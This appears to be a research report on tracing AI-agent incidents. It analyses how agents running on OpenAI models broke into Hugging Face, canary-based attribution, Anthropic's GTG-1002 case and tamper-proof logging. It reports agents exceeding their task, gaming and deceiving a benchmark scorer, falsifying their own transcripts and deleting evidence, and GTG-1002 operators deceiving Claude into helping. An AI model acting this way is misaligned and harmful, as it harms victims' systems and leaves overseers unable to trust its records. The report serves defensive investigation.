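The agents' transcripts, however, showed that most agents running on these models never joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board, so an agent's circumstances mattered as well as its model.

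The figure of 700 depends on what counts as taking part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and mark agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly helped the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. The total therefore includes both agents that broke into servers and agents that only made preparations.

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. One exception concluded that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should stay away. An investigator who knew only that this agent used the board would probably have counted it among the attackers.

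### Who did what

The agents gave themselves names on the board, often based on their tasks. Wijk and colleagues could follow some of them through the whole episode. OpenAI removed part of one name, which appears here as PHASEONE[big].

| Agent | Part in the events |
|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 | Started the main board on 8 July and later asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials |
| PHASEONE[big] | Took over its research and directed large projects to deceive the benchmark's scorer |
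| 38148c | Found and posted credentials on 10 July; first obtained internal Hugging Face data on 11 July |
| CURRENT | Reproduced 38148c's method and posted its version on the board |
| MARB051 | Raised an alert about the discovery and set up a place to organise the attack |
| JAN183411 | First ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, then became a main coordinator |
| LILY | Assigned other agents to parts of the attack |

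Even with this much detail, it is unclear which agent initiated the attack. PHASEONE10841 created the channel and started the search for credentials, but 38148c found them. Wijk and colleagues think 38148c was probably acting on an assignment from MARB051, because its reasoning mentions reporting to "MARB", but they could not confirm this. The number of attacking agents then rose sharply after CURRENT shared its reproduction. Determining which of these steps the attack needed requires the causal tests that come later.

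CURRENT posted its reproduction of 38148c's method, which made the method available to hundreds of agents. Many agents then used much the same method, so Hugging Face could no longer tell from the method alone which of them it was dealing with. If 38148c had kept its discovery to itself, the logs might have shown a single intruder.

PHASEONE[big] was the most prominent coordinator on the board as a whole. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received an assignment that descended from PHASEONE[big]. But most of its assignments concerned the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that it was not a primary coordinator of the intrusion, although it sent some assignments once the attack was under way.

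Most agents also seem to have joined without orders. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour listed a direct assignment or a division of labour as a reason for only 25 of them, and an interest in the scorer for 97. An agent could have more than one reason. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, the attack had coordinators but did not depend on a chain of command, and an investigator who looked only for a leader would have missed why most agents joined.

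Many of the agents meet the definition of a knowing participant. Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised that the activity was outside their task. Some raised ethical objections in their reasoning, but these rarely changed what they did. This finding rests partly on searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it is better evidence about the group than about any particular agent.

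Working out the order of these events was difficult because the transcripts had only approximate start and end times. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and estimated the times of the steps in between. To test this method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time. However, estimates could be hours off where an agent had rarely seen the time.

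That is good enough to put the main discoveries in order. OpenAI's list of events puts the credentials at 09:41 on 10 July, the first internal data at 04:38 on 11 July and the first commands on a server at 16:07 that day. Wijk and colleagues give 09:40, 04:40 and about 16:00. The two accounts agree less well on the number of credentials. Wijk and colleagues write that 38148c found two that worked, while OpenAI counts fourteen. The agreement on times is reassuring about the method, but both accounts rely on OpenAI's records, so they don't independently confirm that the records are right.

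### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

The board had no logins that tied a message to its writer, so an agent could post under any name, and nothing on the board would have shown that the name was false. To find out who had written a message, Wijk and colleagues had to find the point in an agent's transcript where the agent wrote it. They called this message tracing.

They also used it to check whether they had enough transcripts. If a random message has no writer in the collection, the collection is probably missing an agent, so few of the agents that posted are missing when nearly every message has a writer.

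For the final test, they drew 100 messages at random from those that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out pieces of files. An AI analyst then searched all the transcripts for the writer of each one. It traced 93 messages to a particular agent and a particular action. For six more it identified the likely agent but not the action, in most cases because that part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the remaining message to any agent. (The itemised reasons in the report add up to seven messages instead of six, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

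Wijk and colleagues give these counts without margins of error. A common way to calculate one is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of true proportions that are reasonably compatible with a sample:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the sample proportion, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In an earlier set of data, the investigators initially traced three of fifteen attack messages, so p is 0.2 and n is 15, which gives a range of about 7% to 45%.

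| What was counted | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final data: messages traced to an agent and an action | 93 of 100 | 86–97% |
| Final data: messages traced at least to a likely agent | 99 of 100 | 95–99.8% |
| Earlier data: attack messages traced in the first search | 3 of 15 | 7–45% |
| Earlier data: the same messages, after a more detailed search by OpenAI | 6 of 15 | 20–64% |
| Earlier data: attack messages in a larger OpenAI sample | 25% of about 300 | 20–30% |
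| Agents with assignments descending from PHASEONE[big] | 9 of 30 | 17–48% |

Wijk and colleagues conclude from the final test that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board. The sample is consistent with that, though it does not quite rule out a figure just below 95%. The result for PHASEONE[big] is much less precise. Its assignments may have reached a sixth of the agents or almost half of them, and a sample of 30 is too small to tell which.

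These intervals reflect the chance involved in choosing which messages to trace, but they don't account for mistakes in the tracing. Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI both searched for the writers of the same fifteen messages. OpenAI identified the writers of twice as many, although neither the messages nor the transcripts had changed, because the first search had missed some.

### How the choice of transcripts changed the findings

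Wijk and colleagues received their data in stages. On their first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more, all chosen by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. Late in the visit, they also received the full contents of the main board, which had some 1.2 million entries because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

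The poor tracing results came from these roughly 285 transcripts. On the second visit, in early August, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of those 15 to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced a quarter of them. The transcripts OpenAI had picked out as relevant to the intrusion therefore contained only a minority of the agents' messages about it.

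Selecting transcripts by signs of an intrusion favours agents whose actions resemble the intrusion the investigator already knows about. An agent that assigned work or passed on a discovery could be important without leaving those signs. The collection was also a poor basis for estimating how common any behaviour was, because the agents in it were not a random sample.

For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym agent that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The near-complete tracing results come from this set. They aren't exactly comparable with the earlier results, because the final sample covered all kinds of messages and the earlier figures covered only messages about the attack, but the improvement is far too large for that difference to explain.

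After their second visit, Wijk and colleagues were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. From the fuller collection, they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for the name of a project phase, was an agent. They had been unsure whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent, and tracing showed that it usually did. They could also follow projects from one agent to the next.

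On the third visit, the investigators also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. They found it this time partly because they had new transcripts and partly because they had begun to search specifically for tampering.

The account of the agents' motives also changed. Hugging Face had inferred from their actions that they were trying to steal the solutions to the test. The transcripts suggest that most were more interested in how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. An AI analyst classified interest in the scorer as the main motive of about 60% of the agents it examined, and interest in solutions or other agents' records as the main motive of about 30%. The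 two motives are hard to separate, and OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents feared.

The final collection of transcripts could be missing agents that joined the attack but communicated only outside the main board, and their absence would not lower the tracing score. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by looking for agents that had used the main board, and the investigators tested the collection with messages from that same board. Wijk and colleagues found agents exchanging information elsewhere, but their searches suggest that these exchanges were a small share of the total.

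### What weakened the evidence

The agents shared many of their credentials. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same Artifactory login, and removed it from new runs only in early July. During the attack, agents posted Hugging Face credentials on the board for others to use. Only OpenAI's transcripts could show which agent had used a particular one.

Names on the board were not reliable either. Early on 13 July, an agent admitted to accidentally posting under another agent's name and setting off an action that nobody intended. Another agent raised the possibility of deliberate impersonation in its reasoning, since anyone could post under any name.

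The agents responded with a signing scheme. Each participating agent created a pair of matching digital keys and published one on the board beside its name. It kept the other secret and used it to sign its messages. Anybody with the published key could check that a message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody had changed the text. An agent called CDA23 appears to have started this, mainly so that agents could trust instructions to go ahead with a joint action or hold off. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys, and Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages.

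This scheme is of little use to an investigator. Less than 1% of the text messages on the board are signed, and the first key appeared at 07:33 on 13 July, two days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. No signature covers the discovery of the credentials, the first theft of data or the assignments that followed. No one outside the group vouched for the keys, so an agent could claim any name by publishing a key under it first. Matching signatures on two messages therefore show only that the same key-holder wrote both. Wijk and colleagues also found an agent that apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

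The falsified transcripts are a more serious problem. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the record of a tool call shows an action or result that differs from what really happened. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the benchmark's automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents were trying to mislead a later inquiry. But the search missed some cases, including one involving PHASEONE10841, and a more careful falsification would have been harder to notice.

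OpenAI's report seems to contradict this. It says that none of the manipulation attempts OpenAI observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs. Until someone explains the difference, a transcript's record of an important action is better evidence if the action also appears in Hugging Face's server logs, because altering those was a separate and harder task for the agents.

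Other activity is missing altogether. OpenAI occasionally had to restart the agents' environments, which also restarted for other reasons, and each restart erased the latest part of an agent's transcript. Some transcripts also end too early. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they have a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, even though they have transcripts from nearly all the agents that wrote there. OpenAI erased the messages on an earlier board when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July. It copied the main board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access and might have been able to edit it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents edited it much, but keeping records where agents cannot reach them would remove this doubt.

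Finally, the investigators depended heavily on AI. Nobody could have read the more than one thousand transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, but they made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

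The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that an analyst had lied, but they are not confident they would have detected a lie.

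This affects nearly all the figures in this case. AI analysts did the tracing, counted the attackers and found the falsified tool calls, so a systematic error on their part would affect all three results, and larger samples would not correct it. The investigators checked what they could by hand, and OpenAI repeated some of the tracing. The evidence for the operator's identity is stronger because it consists of matching records from two companies.

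Hugging Face also used AI analysts but avoided this conflict. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another developer, on its own machines. GLM-5.2 had no part in the attack, though it could still make mistakes. Running it locally also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send stolen credentials to another company.

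### Evidence on the public internet

All the evidence about individual agents came from OpenAI until September, when a group of outsiders found traces that the agents had left in public. Three of them run a start-up called Parse, and on 11 September they learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking into this, they came across pieces of code in links from a public link-shortening service.

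Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the investigators then collected links from the period of the attack, joined the pieces and decoded more than 80,000 programs and other payloads. One program scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another set of links referred to OpenAI's Artifactory. These two findings connected the links to the intrusion without any help from the operator.

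Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched the findings of its own investigation. It knew the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this list of links, which had remained public for over two months. The links contained credentials, which Hugging Face had revoked in July.

The outsiders reported behaviour that the companies had not made public, including that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages. They also reported that agents tried to delete evidence of their work. Wijk and colleagues had found only rare and weak signs that agents reasoned about avoiding detection by people, but warned that their searches could have missed stronger examples. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because an agent may delete evidence without intending to hide it from a person. The transcripts from the same hours might show whether these agents intended to hide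 it.

These public traces are valuable because OpenAI did not select them, but they are less useful for telling the agents apart. A decoded program shows what some agent tried to run, but not whether it worked, and a program shared on the board could have come from any of the agents. Someone with access to OpenAI's transcripts could find out which agent wrote it by searching them for the same code, much as Wijk and colleagues traced the messages.

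## Finding the account and the operator behind the agents

Hugging Face and OpenAI found their link because both were investigating at the same time and could compare credentials. Most victims will not have that opportunity. A victim can record what an agent did, where its connections came from and which logins it used, but cannot tell from these records which account paid for the agent's model calls. The model provider knows the account and has the model's input and output text. It cannot see what the agent did with that output, because the agent's tools usually run on the operator's machines.

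In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to connect the two halves of the evidence. They acknowledge that human hackers leave the same split evidence and that investigators can already connect the halves with platform records, payment trails and court orders. But they are concerned that each case requires a separate inquiry across several organisations, and that agents may cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

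### Planting a signal for the provider to find

The method relies on a canary, a distinctive signal planted where the agent will read it. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the signal ends up in the model provider's logs, which link it to an account.

Suppose an unknown agent keeps messaging a clinic's booking desk, posing as different patients to obtain personal details. The clinic reports this to an authority, meaning a body entitled to make such requests, like a police force or a platform's abuse team. The method then has four steps:

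1. The authority replies to the agent through the booking desk and includes a made-up reference code, BK-7Q4M2X.
2. It notes that the agent received the reply at 10:14. It sends the code to each participating provider and asks for a search from 10:12 to 10:16, which allows for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window. A session is one connected series of model calls, such as a conversation.
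4. A provider that finds the code also has the account. It can warn the operator, suspend the account or give the result to the authority for further investigation.

The code is a lexical canary, a distinctive sequence of characters that the provider finds by exact matching. Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough stretch of the agent's input will work if it is unique within the window. An authority could therefore sometimes trace the agent without planting a code, by using text from an unusual file that the agent had already opened, provided that the logs still exist.

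Exact matching fails when the wording changes. Speech recognition may mishear a code, and an agent may replace its earlier messages with a summary to save space. An operator trying to avoid detection can also use software to rewrite everything before the model sees it.

A semantic canary is meant to survive this. It is a property such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the purpose of a web page, which the provider detects with a classifier. A single property, such as an angry mood, is too common to identify anyone, so the authority draws *k* properties at random from a prepared list. A session matches if the classifier finds at least *m* of them. If each property occurred independently in 10% of ordinary conversations, only about 0.9% of those conversations would contain at least three of a given five properties.

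The random draw also protects the signal from an operator who knows the list. A list of thirty properties has 142,506 possible sets of five. Chocron and colleagues choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so an operator who removes them all should end up with a less useful agent.

### What the method takes for granted

The authority must be able to reach the agent, which is easy if the agent answers messages or phone calls. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go and plant the signal there, for example on the next machine in a sequence the agent is scanning. If the prediction is wrong, the authority gets no evidence, but the error doesn't implicate anyone.

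The provider must keep logs that link sessions to accounts. When an authority requests a search of those logs, the provider must check that the authority is entitled to ask, search honestly, hide the request from the operator, and keep a record of it. Chocron and colleagues exclude dishonest providers from their analysis.

These conditions are harder to meet when the provider and the operator are the same company. In the July intrusion, Hugging Face could have chosen a unique file that the agents had read and asked OpenAI to search for it. But OpenAI would have been searching for its own agents, and a search limited to customer accounts would have missed an internal test. Hugging Face also could not have kept the request from the operator.

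### Detection rates and false matches

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings, none using a provider's real logs. The first used 200,000 synthetic conversations, and the second used web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. In the third, an agent running on a small open-weight model attempted fifteen hacking exercises.

Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. The search recovered every code planted in a conversation and every identifier planted in a server response during the hacking exercises. On web pages, the main risk was that ordinary processing would discard the code before it reached the model. Codes in visible text and file names survived better than codes in hidden page data.

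The results for semantic canaries varied more. The table gives one setting for each type of content, with five planted properties. The last two columns show how many marked sessions the provider still found after an adversary rewrote the content, either without or with the list of properties.

| Content | Properties required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | Found after general rewriting | Found after rewriting with the list |
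|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Chocron and colleagues' conclusion that the protocol withstands adaptive transformations fits the web results but not the conversations, where an informed adversary escaped about four times in five. The protocol is more robust on web pages because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text.

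Planting more properties helps. In a separate test with nine properties, informed rewriting reduced detection in conversations from 100% to 84.7%. It also doubled the messages' length and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers, details a scammer would probably need. An adversary who knew everything except the random draw could block every match, but only by discarding 84% of ordinary conversations or 46% of ordinary web pages.

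The evidence of lost performance is weaker for the hacking agent. Its success rate was 46% on unmarked exercises and fell to between 9% and 25% when an informed adversary rewrote the pages. But planting the properties without an adversary also produced rates from 21% to 50%, so much of the variation may be noise.

The detection rates may also be somewhat too high. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data, and Chocron and colleagues did not correct for this. For the hacking exercises, they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing the results and estimated the false-match rate from only 150 sessions.

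Searching for an exact code takes little compute. Search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, and searching the stored tokens was about twice as fast as searching characters. The largest test covered 13,000 documents, so the claim that this scales to a large provider is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one for exact matching. A semantic search takes more compute because the provider has to run a classifier on every active session, but providers already run similar classifiers to detect misuse.

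### How the window and the signal affect false matches

The expected number of false matches is the number of unrelated conversations in the window multiplied by the chance that each one matches. If a provider has 10,000 conversations under way at any moment and 1,000 new ones start every minute, a four-minute window covers 14,000 conversations, an hour covers 70,000 and a day covers 1.45 million.

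The code in the clinic example has six random characters, each a letter or a digit, so there are about 2.18 billion possible codes. We assume every unrelated conversation contains one random code of the same form. The semantic rows use false-match rates that Chocron and colleagues measured for conversations.

| Signal | Chance of a false match per session | Four minutes | One hour | One day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
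| Six-character code | 1 in 2.18 billion | 0.000006 | 0.00003 | 0.0007 |
| At least 6 of 9 properties | 0.2% | 28 | 140 | 2,900 |
| At least 3 of 5 properties | 1.5% | 210 | 1,050 | 21,750 |

A match on a random code is close to proof that the text reached that session, and the length of the window hardly affects accuracy. A semantic signal produces 28 innocent candidates even with the stricter rule and the shortest window. The same rule finds the right conversation 79% of the time, so a candidate picked at random has less than a 3% chance of being the right one. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the output as a ranked list for people to review.

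The authority could shorten that list by repeating the exercise with a new random draw. If errors in the two rounds were independent, the expected number of false matches would fall from 28 to about 0.06. The chance of finding the right session in both rounds would also fall, to 62%. But the errors may well be correlated, because a long, varied conversation is more likely to match any set of properties.

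### When there are several agents

The evaluation scored one session at a time, so it doesn't show how well the method would work against a group. If an operator runs all its agents on one account, a single match identifies that account. The provider can then look at the account's other sessions, but should not assume that they all took part. To tell the agents apart, the victim's server could put a new code in every response, so that each code can be traced to the session that received it.

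An agent may also pass the signal on. Suppose one agent reads a code on a victim's server and posts it to a message board, where 200 other agents see it within two minutes. The provider finds 201 matches, none of them accidental, but only one agent touched the server. If the logs are complete, the earliest match probably belongs to that agent. The later matches show which agents received the code, which helps investigators reconstruct how an attack spread.

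Semantic signals are less likely to pass from one agent to another. If one agent reads a marked page and passes on only a password, the agent that uses the password does not receive the page's style or layout, so it will not match the signal.

A careless search for a code could identify the victim as the attacker. If a victim gives its logs to a commercial model to read after an attack, as Hugging Face first tried to do, any code in those logs will also appear in the victim's own sessions.

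Using several providers divides the evidence again, because each provider can search only its own logs. False matches also add up, so ten providers like the one in the example would return 280 innocent candidates instead of 28. An agent that runs on the operator's own hardware leaves no provider logs, and Chocron and colleagues exclude this case. They argue that most capable agents, including those that criminals use, depend on hosted models. That may change as open-weight models improve, and an operator can already combine hosted and self-hosted models.

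### When the account belongs to someone else

Finding the account does not always identify the operator. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups that used stolen API keys, the credentials that software uses to call a model, in their attacks. The activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. One French-speaking activist hacker used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations, rotating between the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'.

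Fraudulent resellers use stolen keys to sell cheap access to models, so one account may carry the work of many strangers. A canary would still lead to the right account, and the provider could cut off the agent. But the provider would need other evidence to find the operator, such as the addresses the calls came from or the content of the operator's instructions.

### Giving agents identifiers

Another approach is to identify agents before anything goes wrong. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that deployers attach identifiers to certain outputs, such as purchases. An identifier could indicate only that an agent was involved, or it could link the action to a particular agent and its user, developer and deployer.

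*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) assigns the identifier to an instance, such as a single chat session. This would help with joint bypasses, because fifty agents running on one model would each have their own identifier even if they shared a login. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares these identifiers to the numbers an operating system gives running programs, which let an administrator stop one program without shutting down the rest.

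Proposals differ on who would issue the identifiers. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, the deployer adds them with the developer's help. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. It suggests linking the two so an outsider who encounters an agent can ask its home organisation to confirm that the agent exists.

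A public registry is a third option. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype of one for AI systems that contribute to scientific research. Each record contains a permanent identifier, the agent's name and type, its base model and version, and the human operator linked to it. An investigator with this record would immediately know who runs the agent. But the identifier belongs to a lasting contributor, so several running instances could presumably share one, and the investigator would still have to tell them apart.

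Such records could also expose the people behind harmless agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. Restricting who can see an identifier, as *Visibility into AI Agents* envisages, would reduce this risk. The canary method avoids permanent identification because ordinary operators disclose nothing until an authority requests a search. However, a false match can then draw an innocent customer into an inquiry.

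A greater difficulty is that malicious operators have no reason to register, and those who do can steal someone else's identifier. Chan argues that key actors could strongly want identifiers and could encourage others to adopt them. For instance, a bank might refuse payments from unidentified agents. This works where the agent needs the other party's consent. A website that also serves ordinary software would struggle to enforce such a rule, because an agent could pass for a traditional program, which has no identifier.

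Identifiers are therefore most useful when an honest operator's agent causes harm by accident. They would have helped less at Hugging Face, where the agents entered with stolen credentials through another victim's computing environment.

### GTG-1002: a provider attributes an attack from its own logs

Sometimes the provider notices the attack first. In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's detection systems flagged suspicious use of Claude, and human investigators followed up. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified organisations that had been targeted. The group behind the activity, which Anthropic called GTG-1002, had tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a handful of cases.

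The operators had built a framework that gave the harmless-looking parts of each attack to separate Claude agents. They also told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified in December 2025 that the attackers used a network of many accounts, each with separate instances of the model working on parts of the attacks (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). A canary that reached one of these agents would have exposed one account, and Anthropic would still have had to find the others.

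Anthropic had direct evidence of what the accounts did with Claude, but it could not see activity elsewhere. It also concluded with high confidence that GTG-1002, the group it believed controlled the accounts, was Chinese state-sponsored, but its November report did not set out the evidence for this.

Some of that evidence emerged in interviews and testimony. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, pointed to overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and to targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks and that the technical evidence included the infrastructure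 they used to hide their access to Claude. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

The infrastructure is potentially the strongest of these clues, since Skopik and Pahi's experts considered it the hardest kind to fake. However, outsiders cannot assess an overlap without knowing which servers or services were involved. Working hours are easy to imitate, and several other places share China's time zone, but the hours were still informative here because people had to approve the main steps. The holiday narrows the possibilities further, although one quiet day could have another explanation.

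A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the report gave defenders neither an "attribution hint" nor any indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as an attacker's addresses or tools, that others can look for in their own systems. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that without these indicators, an organisation could not tell whether the same group had attacked it. Without them, outside researchers also could not compare GTG-1002 with groups they already knew.

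Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This answers part of the practical complaint, since those organisations could check their systems, but the public can't use it to check the attribution. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques and campaigns, describes GTG-1002 more cautiously as a "likely China nexus" espionage actor.

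Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with access to private models would have had little reason to use Claude, where it was likely to be caught, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. Graham's simpler explanation was that they used an American model because it was the best available. Both explanations are compatible with Chinese state involvement, but if Saade is right, the visible clues are harder to interpret, because attackers who want to be seen may choose which clues to leave.

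The attribution to China may well be correct, but the public case for it depends largely on trust in Anthropic. The link between Hugging Face's intruder and OpenAI was instead based on records that two companies held separately.

Anthropic's September 2026 report is more open, publishing indicators for several groups and sometimes citing outside corroboration. In one case, researchers tracking the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner supplied a tip about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of people involved. Anthropic also reports that GTG-1002's methods have since spread to criminals and lone activists, so the group's skill is weak evidence of who was behind it.

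Investigators can have good evidence of who the operator is and still not know who the client is. Anthropic traced about seventy fake news websites to a single account and then to a French advertising agency. The sites took different political positions for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying. Some of the content suggested a customer with an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned it.

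## Keeping a record that the agents cannot alter

After finding the operator, an investigator must establish what each agent did, which depends on records made while the agents were running. In the Hugging Face case, those records had gaps, and agents had falsified some of them. A better record would cover everything that passed between the agents, and they would not be able to alter it.

### How influence travels between agents

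In ordinary software, the code determines which inputs lead to which actions, so an investigator can often work out the cause of an action from the code and the system's logs. An AI agent instead chooses its actions based on the text in its context. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or the agent may have followed a malicious instruction in a document, its long-term memory or another agent's message. The system's log shows the same deletion in every case.

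When several agents are involved, the text that one agent acts on may have passed through others first. For example, one agent reads a web page and saves a note in shared memory. A week later, a second agent uses the note to write a file, and another company's agent acts on the file. Each company has logs of only its own part, so nobody has the whole history.

The logs may come from the agents under investigation or the software that runs them. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) start from this assumption in *HANSARD*. They want a record that can withstand outsiders who plant instructions in what agents read, agents that expect an investigation and try to mislead it, and dishonest recorders that omit, reorder or invent entries.

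### Why operating-system logs are not enough

BackTracker, which King and Chen presented in 2003, reconstructs break-ins from an operating system's events. It starts with a suspicious file or process and traces back through the process that wrote the file, the program that started that process and the data that program had read, until it reaches a likely point of entry. This works because programs on one machine mostly affect each other through files, processes and network connections, all of which the operating system handles.

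Suppose the clinic's website agent publishes a list of patients because it read in shared memory that the manager had approved it. The operating system can record that a program read the memory file and later sent data to the website, but not which sentence in the file led to the publication. As Sardianos and colleagues point out, the operating system cannot observe this link, so recording more system events would not help.

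Even on ordinary computers, investigators struggle with long-running programs. If a browser opens 500 pages and then saves a file, a simple dependency graph links the file to all 500 pages. Researchers call this dependency explosion. One remedy is to divide the program's run into smaller units of work.

The problem is worse for agents because a model processes its whole context before each action, so any item in it might have shaped any later action. If six agents share a memory of 200 notes and each then takes 50 actions, there are 6 × 50 × 200 = 60,000 possible links between notes and actions. A graph of all of them would be useless to an investigator.

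HANSARD would reduce the number of links by treating all the text that arrives from one source at one time as a single item, so a long web page counts once. Software would then compare the wording and meaning of each item with the action and discard unlikely links. This comparison can make mistakes, because an agent can follow an instruction without repeating its words, and two texts can be similar without one having influenced the other. If the investigator can inspect the model's internals, they can also estimate which text influenced its output. Sardianos and colleagues use these estimates only to choose which links to test.

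### HANSARD's recording design

HANSARD is a design for collecting evidence about a group of agents from before they start until after an investigation. Nobody has built or tested it, and Sardianos and colleagues describe it as "an architecture, not a system".

Before the agents start, the operator signs and publishes a readiness profile that lists the channels the system will record, those it is known to miss, and how long it will keep the data. An investigator can use the profile to distinguish evidence that the operator never collected from evidence that has disappeared.

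Recorders called witnesses sit at five points that agents have to pass through in order to act. A witness is not an agent and does not follow instructions in the text it records. It keeps its signing key in a protected part of the processor that other software cannot read. In the clinic, the witnesses might record the following:

| Capture point | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|
| Call to a model | The text given to the reminder agent's model, including an instruction hidden in an email |
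| Call to a tool | The website agent publishing the list |
| Message between agents | The reminder agent asking for a list of patients |
| Write to memory | The records agent saving the list in the shared store |
| Delegation of a task | One agent giving another a job, and the authority it passes on |

When text enters an agent's context, the witness attaches a label showing its source, and nobody can change the label afterwards. If an agent later saves something based on a stranger's email to shared memory, the witness can detect that untrusted material is about to become something other agents will trust. HANSARD would raise a warning if nobody had verified the material. The label mainly helps the investigator and the warning system. It does little to protect the agent, because text marked as untrusted still influences agents.

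The entries form a graph of people, agents, model calls, pieces of context, tools, messages, memory and files. Its links show who delegated a task, which text entered a context, and what an agent sent, invoked, wrote or read. An investigator could follow the hidden instruction from the email into the reminder agent's context, and from there to the request, the saved list and the public website. The graph uses terms from PROV-DM, an existing provenance standard, which would make it easier for companies to combine their graphs. It shows the routes influence could have taken, but the investigator still has to test whether it did.

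### Altered and missing entries

The witnesses number the entries on each channel and link them in a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find different data with the same code. Each entry's code in the chain also depends on the previous entry's code, so changing one entry changes every code after it.

A toy version shows how this works. To get an entry's code, multiply the previous code by 7, add the entry's number and the number of patient names involved, and keep the last two digits:

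hₙ = (7hₙ₋₁ + n + xₙ) mod 100, with h₀ = 0

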